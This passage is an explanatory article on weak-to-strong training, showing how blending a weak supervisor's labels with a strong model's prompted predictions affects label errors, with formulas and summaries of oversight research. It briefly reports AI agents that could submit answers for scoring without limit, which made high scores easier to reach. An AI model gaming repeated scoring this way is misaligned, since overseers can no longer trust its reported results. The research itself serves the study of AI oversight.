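# Training a strong model on a blend of weak labels and its own predictions

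## Weak supervisors, strong students and prompted predictions

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable language model on labels from a less capable source. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of writing, and fine-tuning then adapts it to one task with a smaller set of examples, each labelled with an answer. When the labeller (the weak supervisor) makes mistakes that the pretrained model (the strong student) could have avoided, ordinary fine-tuning still teaches the student to reproduce them. One remedy is to make each training label a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer to the same question. A confident answer from the student can then outweigh the supervisor's label, but the student also makes errors.

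Interest in the problem comes from AI safety. Developers steer chatbots largely with human judgements of good and bad behaviour, which works as long as people can tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes future systems that might write millions of lines of code too complicated for even experts to supervise. Researchers could not study such systems directly in 2023, so the paper uses an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system.

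### The three-step experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on true labels. They used its predictions on examples outside its training set as weak labels, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to measure the ceiling, which is how well it could do with perfect supervision.

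All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. (A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.) There were three groups of tasks. The first used 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which the researchers converted into true-or-false questions. Each multiple-choice item became several question-and-answer pairs, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so guessing scores 50%. The second group was chess puzzles, in which the model had to give the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot, so this task is the closest to the practical concern.

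For the language tasks, the supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half for the student. The researchers replaced the student's last layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that has two outputs, and copied its starting weights from those for the tokens "0" and "1". The student therefore began near whatever tendency the pretrained model already had to answer 0 or 1, rather than as a random classifier.

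The design has lasted. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) opens with the same three steps and the same measure of success.

### Performance gap recovered

That measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the weakly trained student 72%, and the student's ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, so its PGR is 0.4. PGR would be 1 if the student did as well with weak labels as with true ones, and 0 if it only matched its supervisor's accuracy. It is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that this happened on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

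PGR is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student recovers, so it can rank students differently from accuracy. In a side experiment on image classification, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise classifiers built on two newer networks. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The second reached a higher accuracy, 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%. PGR is also less reliable when the gap is small, because a point or two of noise in the student's accuracy can change it a lot.

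### Soft labels, cross-entropy and log-odds

The weak label, written w, is the probability that the supervisor gives to the answer "true". If w is 0.8, one could round it up and train the student on a plain "true". Burns and colleagues instead kept the probability for the language and reward tasks, as a soft target for the student to reproduce. A soft label preserves the supervisor's doubt, so that 0.55 and 0.99 do not count as the same instruction. (In chess the weak label was simply the supervisor's most likely move.)

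Training needs a number for how far the student's current probability, q, lies from the target. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[w ln q + (1 − w) ln(1 − q)]

For a given w, this loss is smallest when q equals w. If w = 0.8, a student that also answers 0.8 has a loss of about 0.50, and one that answers 0.95 has a loss of 0.64. The loss therefore penalizes a student for being more confident than its supervisor, even when the student is right. The same problem arises if the true answer is "false" and the supervisor has made a mistake. A student that answers 0.1, which is close to the truth, has a loss of 1.86, whereas copying the mistake would give it a loss of 0.50.

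It often helps to put probabilities on another scale, the log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). Even chances give 0, a probability of 0.8 gives about 1.39, and 0.2 gives −1.39. The scale has no upper or lower end, and it spreads out the region near certainty: going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 1.65, more than going from 0.5 to 0.8. In a classifier with two outputs, the difference between the raw outputs is exactly the log-odds. Calling it z, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z comes out as

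dL/dz = q − w

In the example of the mistaken supervisor, the slope is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Training moves z against the slope, so it pushes the student up towards "true". The expression doesn't include the true answer, so any protection against the supervisor's mistakes has to come from what pretraining has made easy to learn, from stopping early, or from a different target.

### What weak labels alone recovered

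Pretraining gave a good deal of protection. In nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried in 2023, the student beat its supervisor after naive fine-tuning, which is training on the weak labels with nothing added. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. Half is a round figure, and it is too high for the hardest case, the smallest supervisor with the largest student, where they put the median PGR at about 25%.

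Results were worse on the other tasks. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only when supervisor and student were close in size. For a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

EleutherAI, an open research group, later found positive PGR on 21 language datasets with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its standard recipe added the auxiliary confidence loss, a term that pulls the student towards its own current answers. The group explains the effect by analogy with Bayesian inference. The training labels are evidence for the supervisor's crude rules of thumb, which produced them, but pretraining gave the student a stronger prior for the real task. On this account, the student does better than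 its supervisor because it fits its training labels imperfectly.

If so, too much training should do harm, and Burns and colleagues found that it did. In reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch, a single pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so it had little chance to overfit in the ordinary way, by memorising individual examples. Instead, it learned the general pattern of its supervisor's errors and repeated them on new questions.

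To roughly estimate the damage, the researchers stopped training when accuracy on the true test labels peaked. This is cheating, since nobody has those labels in the situation of interest. It raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the model at the end of training, and by 10 points over a student stopped legitimately, based on its fit to held-out weak labels.

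Agreement between student and supervisor also shows that students copy errors. On test questions, it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the two share mistakes. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the two models agree on 80% of questions, they must share mistakes on at least 10% of questions, which is a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last. Their students had no special practice in imitating small models, whereas a future system trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

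Collecting more weak labels is unlikely to help. With unlimited data, a student that fits its weak labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves the related result that plain training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the true answers.

### A second label, read from a prompt

The student can also answer the questions before any fine-tuning. We give it a prompt containing the question and a proposed answer, then look at the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) ends its prompts with "I think this Claim is", so that the natural next token is "True" or "False". Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "True" and 0.10 to "False", with the remaining 0.60 spread over tokens that do not answer the question. Dividing the probability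 of "True" by the total for the two answers gives the prompted prediction, p = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In log-odds, this is ln 0.30 − ln 0.10, or about 1.10, and the remaining 0.60 does not enter the calculation.

This gives a second label for every training example, on the same scale as w, and takes one run of the model. It needs no human and no true labels. The second label also doesn't depend on the weak supervisor, so the two might be wrong on different examples.

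In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with probability 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, but only when the model saw the options and answered with a single-token label such as "(B)". Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Calibration improved with model size, and was better when the prompt included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) than when it contained only the question (zero-shot).

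Wen, Ankner and colleagues give more reason for caution. Even with a carefully optimised prompt, the zero-shot accuracy of Llama 3 base models was often no better than guessing on all three of their benchmarks: common misconceptions, solutions to school mathematics problems, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Yet the models had the ability, because when the researchers instead searched for labels that were consistent with and predictable from one another, and trained on those, the results on the first two benchmarks matched training on true labels. So a poor p may be due as much to the prompt as to the model.

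### Prompting against fine-tuning

In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on true labels on seven of their language tasks. They prompted the models with short instructions such as "Respond with 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise", either alone or followed by five examples with true labels. Both kinds of prompting did poorly for most model sizes. Accuracy then rose steeply with size, and for the largest models five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

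Of the two prompting methods in that comparison, only zero-shot prompting needs no true labels. Five-shot prompting needs five, but the weak-to-strong setting has none, and accuracy fell when the weak supervisor labelled the five examples instead. The tasks may also favour prompting, because many of the questions, or similar ones, probably appeared in the pretraining data. The researchers conjecture that this helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.

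Fine-tuning on weak labels can make a strong model worse at a task, and chess is the clearest example. The pretraining data included games between fairly strong players, so the larger models could often solve puzzles with no further training. After fine-tuning on the moves of a much weaker supervisor, some students solved fewer puzzles than the same model did zero-shot.

On newer open models, neither weak labels nor the student's own predictions work well alone. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student. Most of their five baselines, which included training on weak labels and zero-shot prompting, had a PGR of only about 0.2. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four of these methods on chat preferences and reached at most 0.23. Anthropic's April 2026 summary of the same work, *Automated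 Alignment Researchers*, reports that nine AI agents then raised the figure to 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made a high score easier to reach. Still, several of the methods they found, including one with a PGR of 0.78, combine the weak label with the student's own prediction.

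## What a blended target is and how the two labels can be combined

The simplest way to use both labels is to average them. For each training example, we compute

t = (1 − α)w + αp

and train the student on t instead of the weak label w. The prompted prediction p is frozen, meaning that it stays the same throughout training. The blending weight α is the student's share of the target. With α = 0 this is ordinary weak-to-strong training, and with α = 1 the supervisor's labels play no part. If the supervisor gives 0.7 to "true", the prompted student gives 0.1, and the shares are equal, the target is 0.40.

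### The arithmetic blend as a penalty

Cross-entropy is linear in its target. Writing L(t, q) for the loss of a student that answers q when the target is t, it follows that

L(t, q) = (1 − α) L(w, q) + α L(p, q)

Training on the averaged label is therefore the same as training on both labels and averaging the two losses. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds is likewise a weighted average, (1 − α)(q − w) + α(q − p), so each label pulls the student's prediction towards itself in proportion to its weight.

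The second loss can be rewritten as L(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q). Here H(p) is the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the prompted prediction is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Since p is frozen, H(p) is constant and doesn't affect training. The blend is therefore equivalent to ordinary weak-label training plus a penalty for moving away from the prompted answer. With p = 0.1, the divergence is about 0.04 if the student answers 0.2, but 0.79 if it answers 0.7 as the supervisor did. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so on new questions the student stays near its prompted answers only to the extent that it generalizes from those examples.

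For the blend to overturn a weak label, it has to land on the other side of 0.5. If w is above 0.5 and p is below it, setting t < 0.5 and solving for α gives

α > (w − 0.5) / (w − p)

To overturn the weak label, the student's share must exceed one third when w = 0.7 and p = 0.1, and 0.69 when w = 0.95 and p = 0.3. If the supervisor gives hard labels, so that w = 1, the threshold is 0.5 / (1 − p), which is at least 0.5. A student with a share of 0.2 therefore can't overturn a hard label, even when p = 0. It can overturn a soft label only if w is below 0.625.

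A blended target that stays on the wrong side of 0.5 may still help. Moving a mistaken target from 0.95 to 0.63 reduces its influence on the strong model, and correctly labelled examples of a similar kind can then outweigh it.

### The product blend

The alternative is to combine the labels on the log-odds scale. Adding the two log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds, hence the name:

ln(t / (1 − t)) = ln(w / (1 − w)) + ln(p / (1 − p))

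For w = 0.7 and p = 0.1, the log-odds are 0.85 and −2.20. Their sum is −1.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.21. Taking a weighted average of the log-odds instead, with weights 1 − α and α, gives a less extreme answer.

| w | p | Arithmetic, equal shares | Log-odds averaged equally | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
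| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

With equal shares, all these rules give the same yes-or-no answer, because each follows the label farther from 0.5, but they differ in how confident the target is. In the second row, the disagreement between the labels lowers the arithmetic blend to 0.63. The sum stays at 0.89 because, on the log-odds scale, 0.95 is strong evidence for yes and 0.3 is only weak evidence for no.

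That is the right answer under certain conditions, which come from Bayes' rule. The rule starts from the prior odds (the odds of "true" before seeing any evidence) and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence, provided the pieces are independent given the true answer. If w is calibrated, its odds already equal the prior odds times the supervisor's factor, and likewise for p. Multiplying the two would count the prior twice, so one copy has to come out. If π is the fraction of examples whose true answer is "true", then

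log-odds(t) = log-odds(w) + log-odds(p) − log-odds(π)

The last term is zero when π = 0.5, which is roughly the case in the balanced language tasks of Burns and colleagues. For other values of π, it can change the result considerably. Suppose only 20% of the answers are "true" and both labels are 0.4. Each label is twice the base rate, so both are evidence for "true", and the full formula combines them to give 0.64. Leaving out the last term gives 0.31.

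So the product assumes that both sources are calibrated, that their errors are independent given the answer, and that the prior odds are even. The last row of the table shows a case where independence fails. If both models give 0.8 because they relied on the same clue, there is only one piece of evidence and the target should be 0.8, but adding the log-odds gives 0.94. Averaging the log-odds avoids this double counting, but it ignores the extra support when the sources are independent.

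The product is also sensitive to extreme probabilities. A hard label has infinite log-odds, so no finite evidence can overturn it, and a supervisor that assigns a probability of 0.999 when it should assign 0.9 will determine the outcome of nearly every disagreement. In the arithmetic blend, a source can move the target by no more than its share of the weight, however confident it is.

### What a fixed share implies

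A fixed α in the arithmetic blend implies an estimate of how often the weak label is right. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2025) proves that when a hard label is blended with a second distribution over the possible answers, the blend's KL divergence from the true distribution is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on how well the second distribution divides its probability among the answers other than the given label. The other is zero when the blend gives the labelled answer its true probability, which can always be achieved by choosing how much weight the hard label gets.

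A true-or-false question has only one other answer, so the only difficulty is choosing α, the share of the blend given to the student's prediction. Suppose the hard label is "true" and has probability r of being right, while the student gives "true" probability p. Setting the blend equal to r gives α = (1 − r) / (1 − p). If r = 0.8, the right share is 0.22 when p = 0.1 and 0.29 when p = 0.3. A fixed share of 0.5 implies that the label is right with probability 0.55 when p = 0.1 and 0.95 when p = 0.9. It makes sense to trust a label more when the student agrees with it, but a fixed α does not necessarily give the right probabilities.

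With more than two classes, Sugiyama and Uchida found that even a constant share could improve accuracy when the second distribution indicated only the one or two most likely classes besides the given label. Their theory also suggests that the quality of the target matters. Their bound on the student's error has two terms, one that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and one that shrinks only with the fourth root. The slower term dominates when the blend is far from the true distribution.

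*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* argues that mixing biased source data with biased weak labels generally can't produce a consistent estimator, one that converges on the truth as the data grow. In the arithmetic blend, for example, t always lies between w and p, so if both stay too high as the data grow, t does too.

### Bootstrapping from current predictions

So far the student's share has come from a prompted prediction that stays fixed during training. Much of the earlier work instead used the student's current prediction, which changes during training, or the predictions of an earlier copy already fine-tuned on the same labels. The formula for the target is the same in each case, but the student's share adds different information.

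The version that uses current predictions comes from image recognition. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) recomputed the target for every batch of examples as a mixture of the given label and the network's current prediction. They reasoned that predictions improve during training, so once a network has learned from many consistent labels, its predictions can justify giving less weight to an inconsistent one. They also warned that a network that relies too little on its labels could become a "delusional agent".

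Their soft version uses the network's probabilities, and the hard version uses its hardened prediction. In their digit experiments, the student's share that worked best was 0.05 for the soft version and 0.2 for the hard one.

The soft version behaves oddly. If we treat the target as a fixed number at each step, the slope is

q − [(1 − α)w + αq] = (1 − α)(q − w)

If the target is treated as a constant, the student's own prediction cancels out of the gradient, and training still moves toward the weak label, only more slowly. Reed and colleagues also differentiated through the target, which makes the loss equal to (1 − α) times the usual cross-entropy plus α times the entropy of the student's prediction. The entropy term rewards the student for being certain of any answer. A frozen p instead holds the student to one particular answer, and if p is uncertain, it keeps the student uncertain too.

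Hard bootstrapping did better in most of the experiments. On a set of face photographs with seven emotion labels, accuracy was 85.3% without bootstrapping, 85.6% with the soft version and 86.8% with the hard one. The gains were much larger for detecting people in images where annotators had left many unmarked. Average precision, a summary score for detection, rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with the soft version and 44.6% with the hard one. An older rule, which ignored the loss on the network's four most confident detections, reached 44.1%, so most of that gain seems to come from handling the missing labels.

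Such small shares do little when many labels are wrong. In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) repeated the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after redrawing 80% of the training labels at random. Final accuracy was 25.3% with plain cross-entropy and 25.7% with hard bootstrapping at a share of 0.2. This is expected from the flip condition, since a wrong hard label still makes up most of the target at that share. Final accuracy rose to 64.2% when they instead set the share for each example according to how likely its label was to be wrong.

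Another way around the limit is to let the student's share of the target grow during training. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) starts each example's target at the given label and, after some initial epochs, repeatedly replaces part of the target with the student's current prediction. If each epoch's update keeps nine tenths of the old target, the given label's weight falls below half after seven updates, and a prediction that stays the same can then overturn it.

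Timing matters because the model's predictions must be reliable by the time the target relies on them. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) criticises an earlier method for needing an accurate estimate of when a network stops learning real patterns and starts memorizing wrong labels. The paper's method, CANOLA, refines soft labels gradually, and its corrections were on average 19% better, in relative terms, than those of Docta, a competing tool.

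### Predictions from an earlier copy

In self-distillation, researchers train a model on the given labels, record its predictions, and then train a fresh copy on a mixture of the two. The predictions are frozen, as in the prompted case, but they come from a model trained on the labels. They can reduce the effect of scattered labeling mistakes, because the first model has averaged over many similar examples. They help less with errors the supervisor makes consistently, because the first model can learn those errors too.

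Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyzed how the earlier copy's share of the target affects linear regression with random label noise. Over the usual range from 0 to 1, a larger share reduces the variance due to noise but increases bias. When there is a lot of noise, the best share can be above 1. The given label then has a negative weight, so the student trains against it, which they call "anti-learning".

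They tested this on image datasets by training only a new final layer on top of a pretrained network. On Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, they replaced half of the training labels with random wrong ones. The second copy improved on the first by 5.2 percentage points with a share of 0.5, 8.5 with a share of 1, 10.0 with a share of 1.5, and 8.6 with a share of 2. With no corrupted labels, training entirely on the first copy's predictions brought no gain.

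A share above 1 is risky with a frozen prompted prediction. For w = 0.7, p = 0.1 and α = 1.5, the target is −0.2, which is not a probability. The weighted sum of losses can still be computed, but it has no minimum. It keeps falling as the student becomes more certain of "false", so something else, such as a penalty on large weights, has to limit that certainty. A negative weight on w also makes sense only if p already contains most of the useful information in the weak labels. That is plausible for a copy trained on those labels, but a prompted student has had no access to them.

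The best share can even be negative. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, studied linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and derived an exact formula:

best α = (R − C) / D

Here R is the first model's mean squared error, C is the average product of its errors and those of a copy trained only on the first model's predictions, and D is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If the penalty is too strong, it shrinks the first model's predictions too much, and the copy's even more. The formula then gives the copy a negative share, which reverses some of the shrinkage. On the real datasets tested, the best share fell between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties.

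Dang and colleagues can estimate this share from the training data in one step, without trying many values. That would be useful in the weak-to-strong setting, where there are no true labels for tuning α. But the estimate is based on how well predictions fit labels like those in the training set. If the supervisor makes systematic mistakes, the method would give the share that leads to the best predictions of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

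Two further theoretical results favour targets more extreme than the model's own probabilities. In a linear model of two noisy classes, *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) finds that the most useful soft labels are consistently more confident than the first model's predictions. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) mixes the soft predictions of two successive copies of the model. In its theoretical setting, some mixing weight gives perfect accuracy whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A weight above 1 extrapolates the small correction between the two copies far enough to change the final answers.

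These results mostly concern random errors. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the content of the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The evidence on how much this hurts self-distillation is mixed. When Das and Sanghavi confined the wrong labels on Caltech-256 to easily confused classes, the gain at a share of 1 fell from 8.5 to 5.8 points, but on two other datasets the gain was larger with structured errors than with random ones.

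### Training on frozen prompted predictions

At α = 1, the frozen blend becomes a form of context distillation, which trains a model to give the same answers without a prompt as it gives with one. This is usually done to build an instruction into the model so that users don't have to repeat it. The loss is again KL(p‖q), where p comes from the prompted model and q from the same model without the prompt. The procedure adds no outside information about which answers are right.

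An experiment with CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, suggests that training a model only on its own predictions helps little. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary zero-shot classification with tuning the model's prompt on the zero-shot predictions as if they were correct labels. The tuning produced only a limited improvement. Methods that used the noisy human labels, with some protection against the noise, did better, even though many of those labels were wrong.

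*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that a language model trained on both real text and its own generated text did best with three generated batches for each real batch. This ratio resembles a blend with α = 0.75, because cross-entropy is linear in the label, so drawing each label at random from one of two sources gives the same average loss as blending them. The comparison is loose because the generated batches contain new text, not second labels for the same text. When a group of models generated the text, the best ratio rose to nine to one, which the paper attributes to greater diversity.

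Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-Robust Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Language Models via External Guidance*, combined noisy labels directly with predictions from a frozen, prompted large language model. They asked this model to classify each text and state its confidence in every possible class. They then fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller pretrained model, on texts with partly corrupted labels. BERT's own predictions were a poor guide to which labels were wrong, because early in fine-tuning it was about as confident on mislabelled texts as on correctly labelled ones. The large model never saw the corrupted labels, so they could not affect its predictions.

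The large model's share of the target, α, varied from text to text. If the large model's first choice matched the given label, BERT trained on that label. If they disagreed and neither model was confident, BERT trained mainly on the given label, so α was close to 0. In the remaining disagreements, α was close to 1 because the large model's confidences replaced the label as a soft target. An extra term in these cases reinforced BERT's own most confident answers.

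One test used 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts on twenty topics, with 40% of the labels switched to a similar topic. Accuracy was 59.65% with ordinary fine-tuning, 70.99% with the best rival method, and 81.97% with the combined method. In a related run, the large model alone labeled 75.34% of the training texts correctly. The student therefore seems to have been more accurate than either source of its labels, although the large model's figure comes from training texts and the others come from test texts.

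The advantage was much smaller when fewer labels were wrong. With 20% of the labels changed at random, the combined method reached 82.04%, compared with 79.15% for ordinary fine-tuning and 81.80% for the best competing method. On three datasets with natural label errors, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning.

In these experiments, a label was very likely to be correct when both sources agreed on it. In the run with 20% random errors, labels that matched the large model's choice were right 99.46% of the time. This is partly because there were twenty topics, so two independent mistakes would rarely land on the same wrong one. Agreement is weaker evidence on a true-or-false question, where two mistakes always match because there is only one wrong answer. For example, if two independent sources are right 80% and 75% of the time, the answers they agree on are right about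 92% of the time.

Errors in prompted predictions also follow patterns. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected zero-shot labels from several large language models for SemEval, a task about the relationship between two words in a sentence. About half of the labels were wrong, and three of the models tended to confuse the same classes. Training BERT on such labels and then refining its predictions, partly by using the labels of similar texts, raised performance by 7.21% on average across tasks.

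## When a second opinion can correct a label, and when it cannot

The argument for blending is that the student's answer carries information the weak label lacks. This is true only if the two sources make different mistakes, the student is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and the student is answering the intended question. Any of these conditions can fail on its own.

### A worked example

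Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of true-or-false questions, the prompted student is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, so they disagree on the other 38%. The student is right and the supervisor wrong on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of questions, which is 63% of the disagreements. When they disagree, the student's answer is therefore more likely to be correct.

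But siding with the student in every disagreement just means using the student's labels, which are 80% right. To beat both sources, we need some way to tell which disagreements the supervisor gets right. Someone who could always tell would label 94% of the questions correctly, missing only those that both sources get wrong.

Now keep the same accuracies, but suppose that the supervisor also misses every question the student misses.

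| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 70% |
| Only the student right | 24% | 10% |
| Only the supervisor right | 14% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 20% |
| Best accuracy from choosing between them | 94% | 80% |

When the weak labels and the student's predictions are wrong on the same questions, no blending weight can do better than the student alone. On the 20% of questions that both get wrong, both labels are on the wrong side of 0.5, so any average of them is too, and adding their log-odds makes the target more confidently wrong. Even if the student is unsure on those questions, the weak label can't correct it because it is also wrong.

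### How much the errors overlap

Real pairs of models fall somewhere between these two columns. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured where. On true-or-false questions, two independent models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree by chance on a fraction

c₀ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

which is 62% in the example. If the observed agreement is c, the overlap score is (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀). Independent errors score 0. In the example, fully shared errors give an agreement of 90% and a score of 0.74. (The score would be 1 only if the two models gave identical answers.) The measure that Goel and colleagues used extends this to multiple-choice questions and to probabilities.

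They then ran weak-to-strong training on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of open models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more on tasks where their errors before training overlapped less with the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for the accuracy gap weakens it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

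On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and the supervisors at 79.2%, and the weakly trained students reached 82.5%. Students fine-tuned on true labels reached 86.3%. Counting the questions that only the supervisor got right raises this to 89.2%, so the weak labels contained information that the students did not learn even from true labels. The weakly trained students did learn some of it, since they correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the students trained on true labels got wrong. Always choosing the student's prediction over the weak label would discard this information.

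Still, independent errors are a poor default assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

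More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for some models having the same developer. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. The trend is mainly a concern for pairs of capable models. A weak supervisor is less capable than its student by design, so their errors should differ more, though this difference may shrink as supervisors improve.

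Agreement between models is also a misleading check when they make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this method overrated the models that were less accurate than the grader, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

In the independent case, suppose the student is confident on half of the questions and unsure on the rest. It is right on 95% of the first half and 65% of the second, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. If we follow the student when it is confident and the supervisor when it is not, we get 95% on one half and 70% on the other, or 82.5% overall, which is slightly better than either source alone.

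The gain depends on the student being more accurate when it is more confident. If the student is actually right 80% of the time in both halves, the same rule gives 80% accuracy in one half and 70% in the other, or 75% overall, which is worse than the 80% from ignoring the supervisor.

Calibration alone isn't enough either, because the probabilities also have to vary. A student that gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but we can't use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model can lose its calibration when the prompt is in the wrong format.

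Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, analysed theoretically when a student beats its supervisor. Their results suggest that, with cross-entropy as the loss, it helps if the student's predictions have lower entropy, meaning they are more confident. But raising every predicted probability of 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the entropy without adding any information about which answers are right.

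### The intended question

A student can also be confident and well calibrated about a different question from the one the labels are meant to answer. For example, a model that predicts how people usually talk about the myth that we use only 10% of our brains might give "true" a probability of 0.9. That could be an accurate estimate of what people write, but it is a confidently wrong answer to whether the claim is true, and in a blend it could override a correct weak label.

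TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, showed that language models repeat popular falsehoods. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied a controlled version of this problem by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

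When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%. The three smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, no model preferred the correct solution, which got between 43.5% and 48.8%. These figures are below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, for which the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

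So pretraining may filter out scattered mistakes in the training text but leave consistent misconceptions. These were tiny models trained on artificial text, so the results are weak evidence of how a large model treats any particular myth. But if the supervisor learned from similar text, it probably learned the same misconceptions, and then the two models' errors overlap as well.

### Random and systematic errors

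How much harm wrong labels do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Take 25 similar questions that all have the same true answer, and suppose each weak label is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The majority of the labels is right about 98% of the time, so a student that learns one answer for all 25 will almost always learn the right one. Now suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate because it gets three out of ten kinds of question entirely wrong. If the 25 questions are of one of those kinds, all 25 labels give the same wrong answer, and adding more labels from the same supervisor would only make the student more confident in it.

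Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a weak model's label is a fixed function of the question, so the usual statistical models of label noise, in which a random process corrupts the true answer, don't apply. Fixed errors can still behave like random ones if the student can't learn what they have in common. In one experiment, Krestnikov kept the same set of possible false answers and changed only how they were chosen for the training text. When the choice followed a pattern that the model could learn, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%.

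Xu and colleagues give an inequality that leads to a similar limit:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

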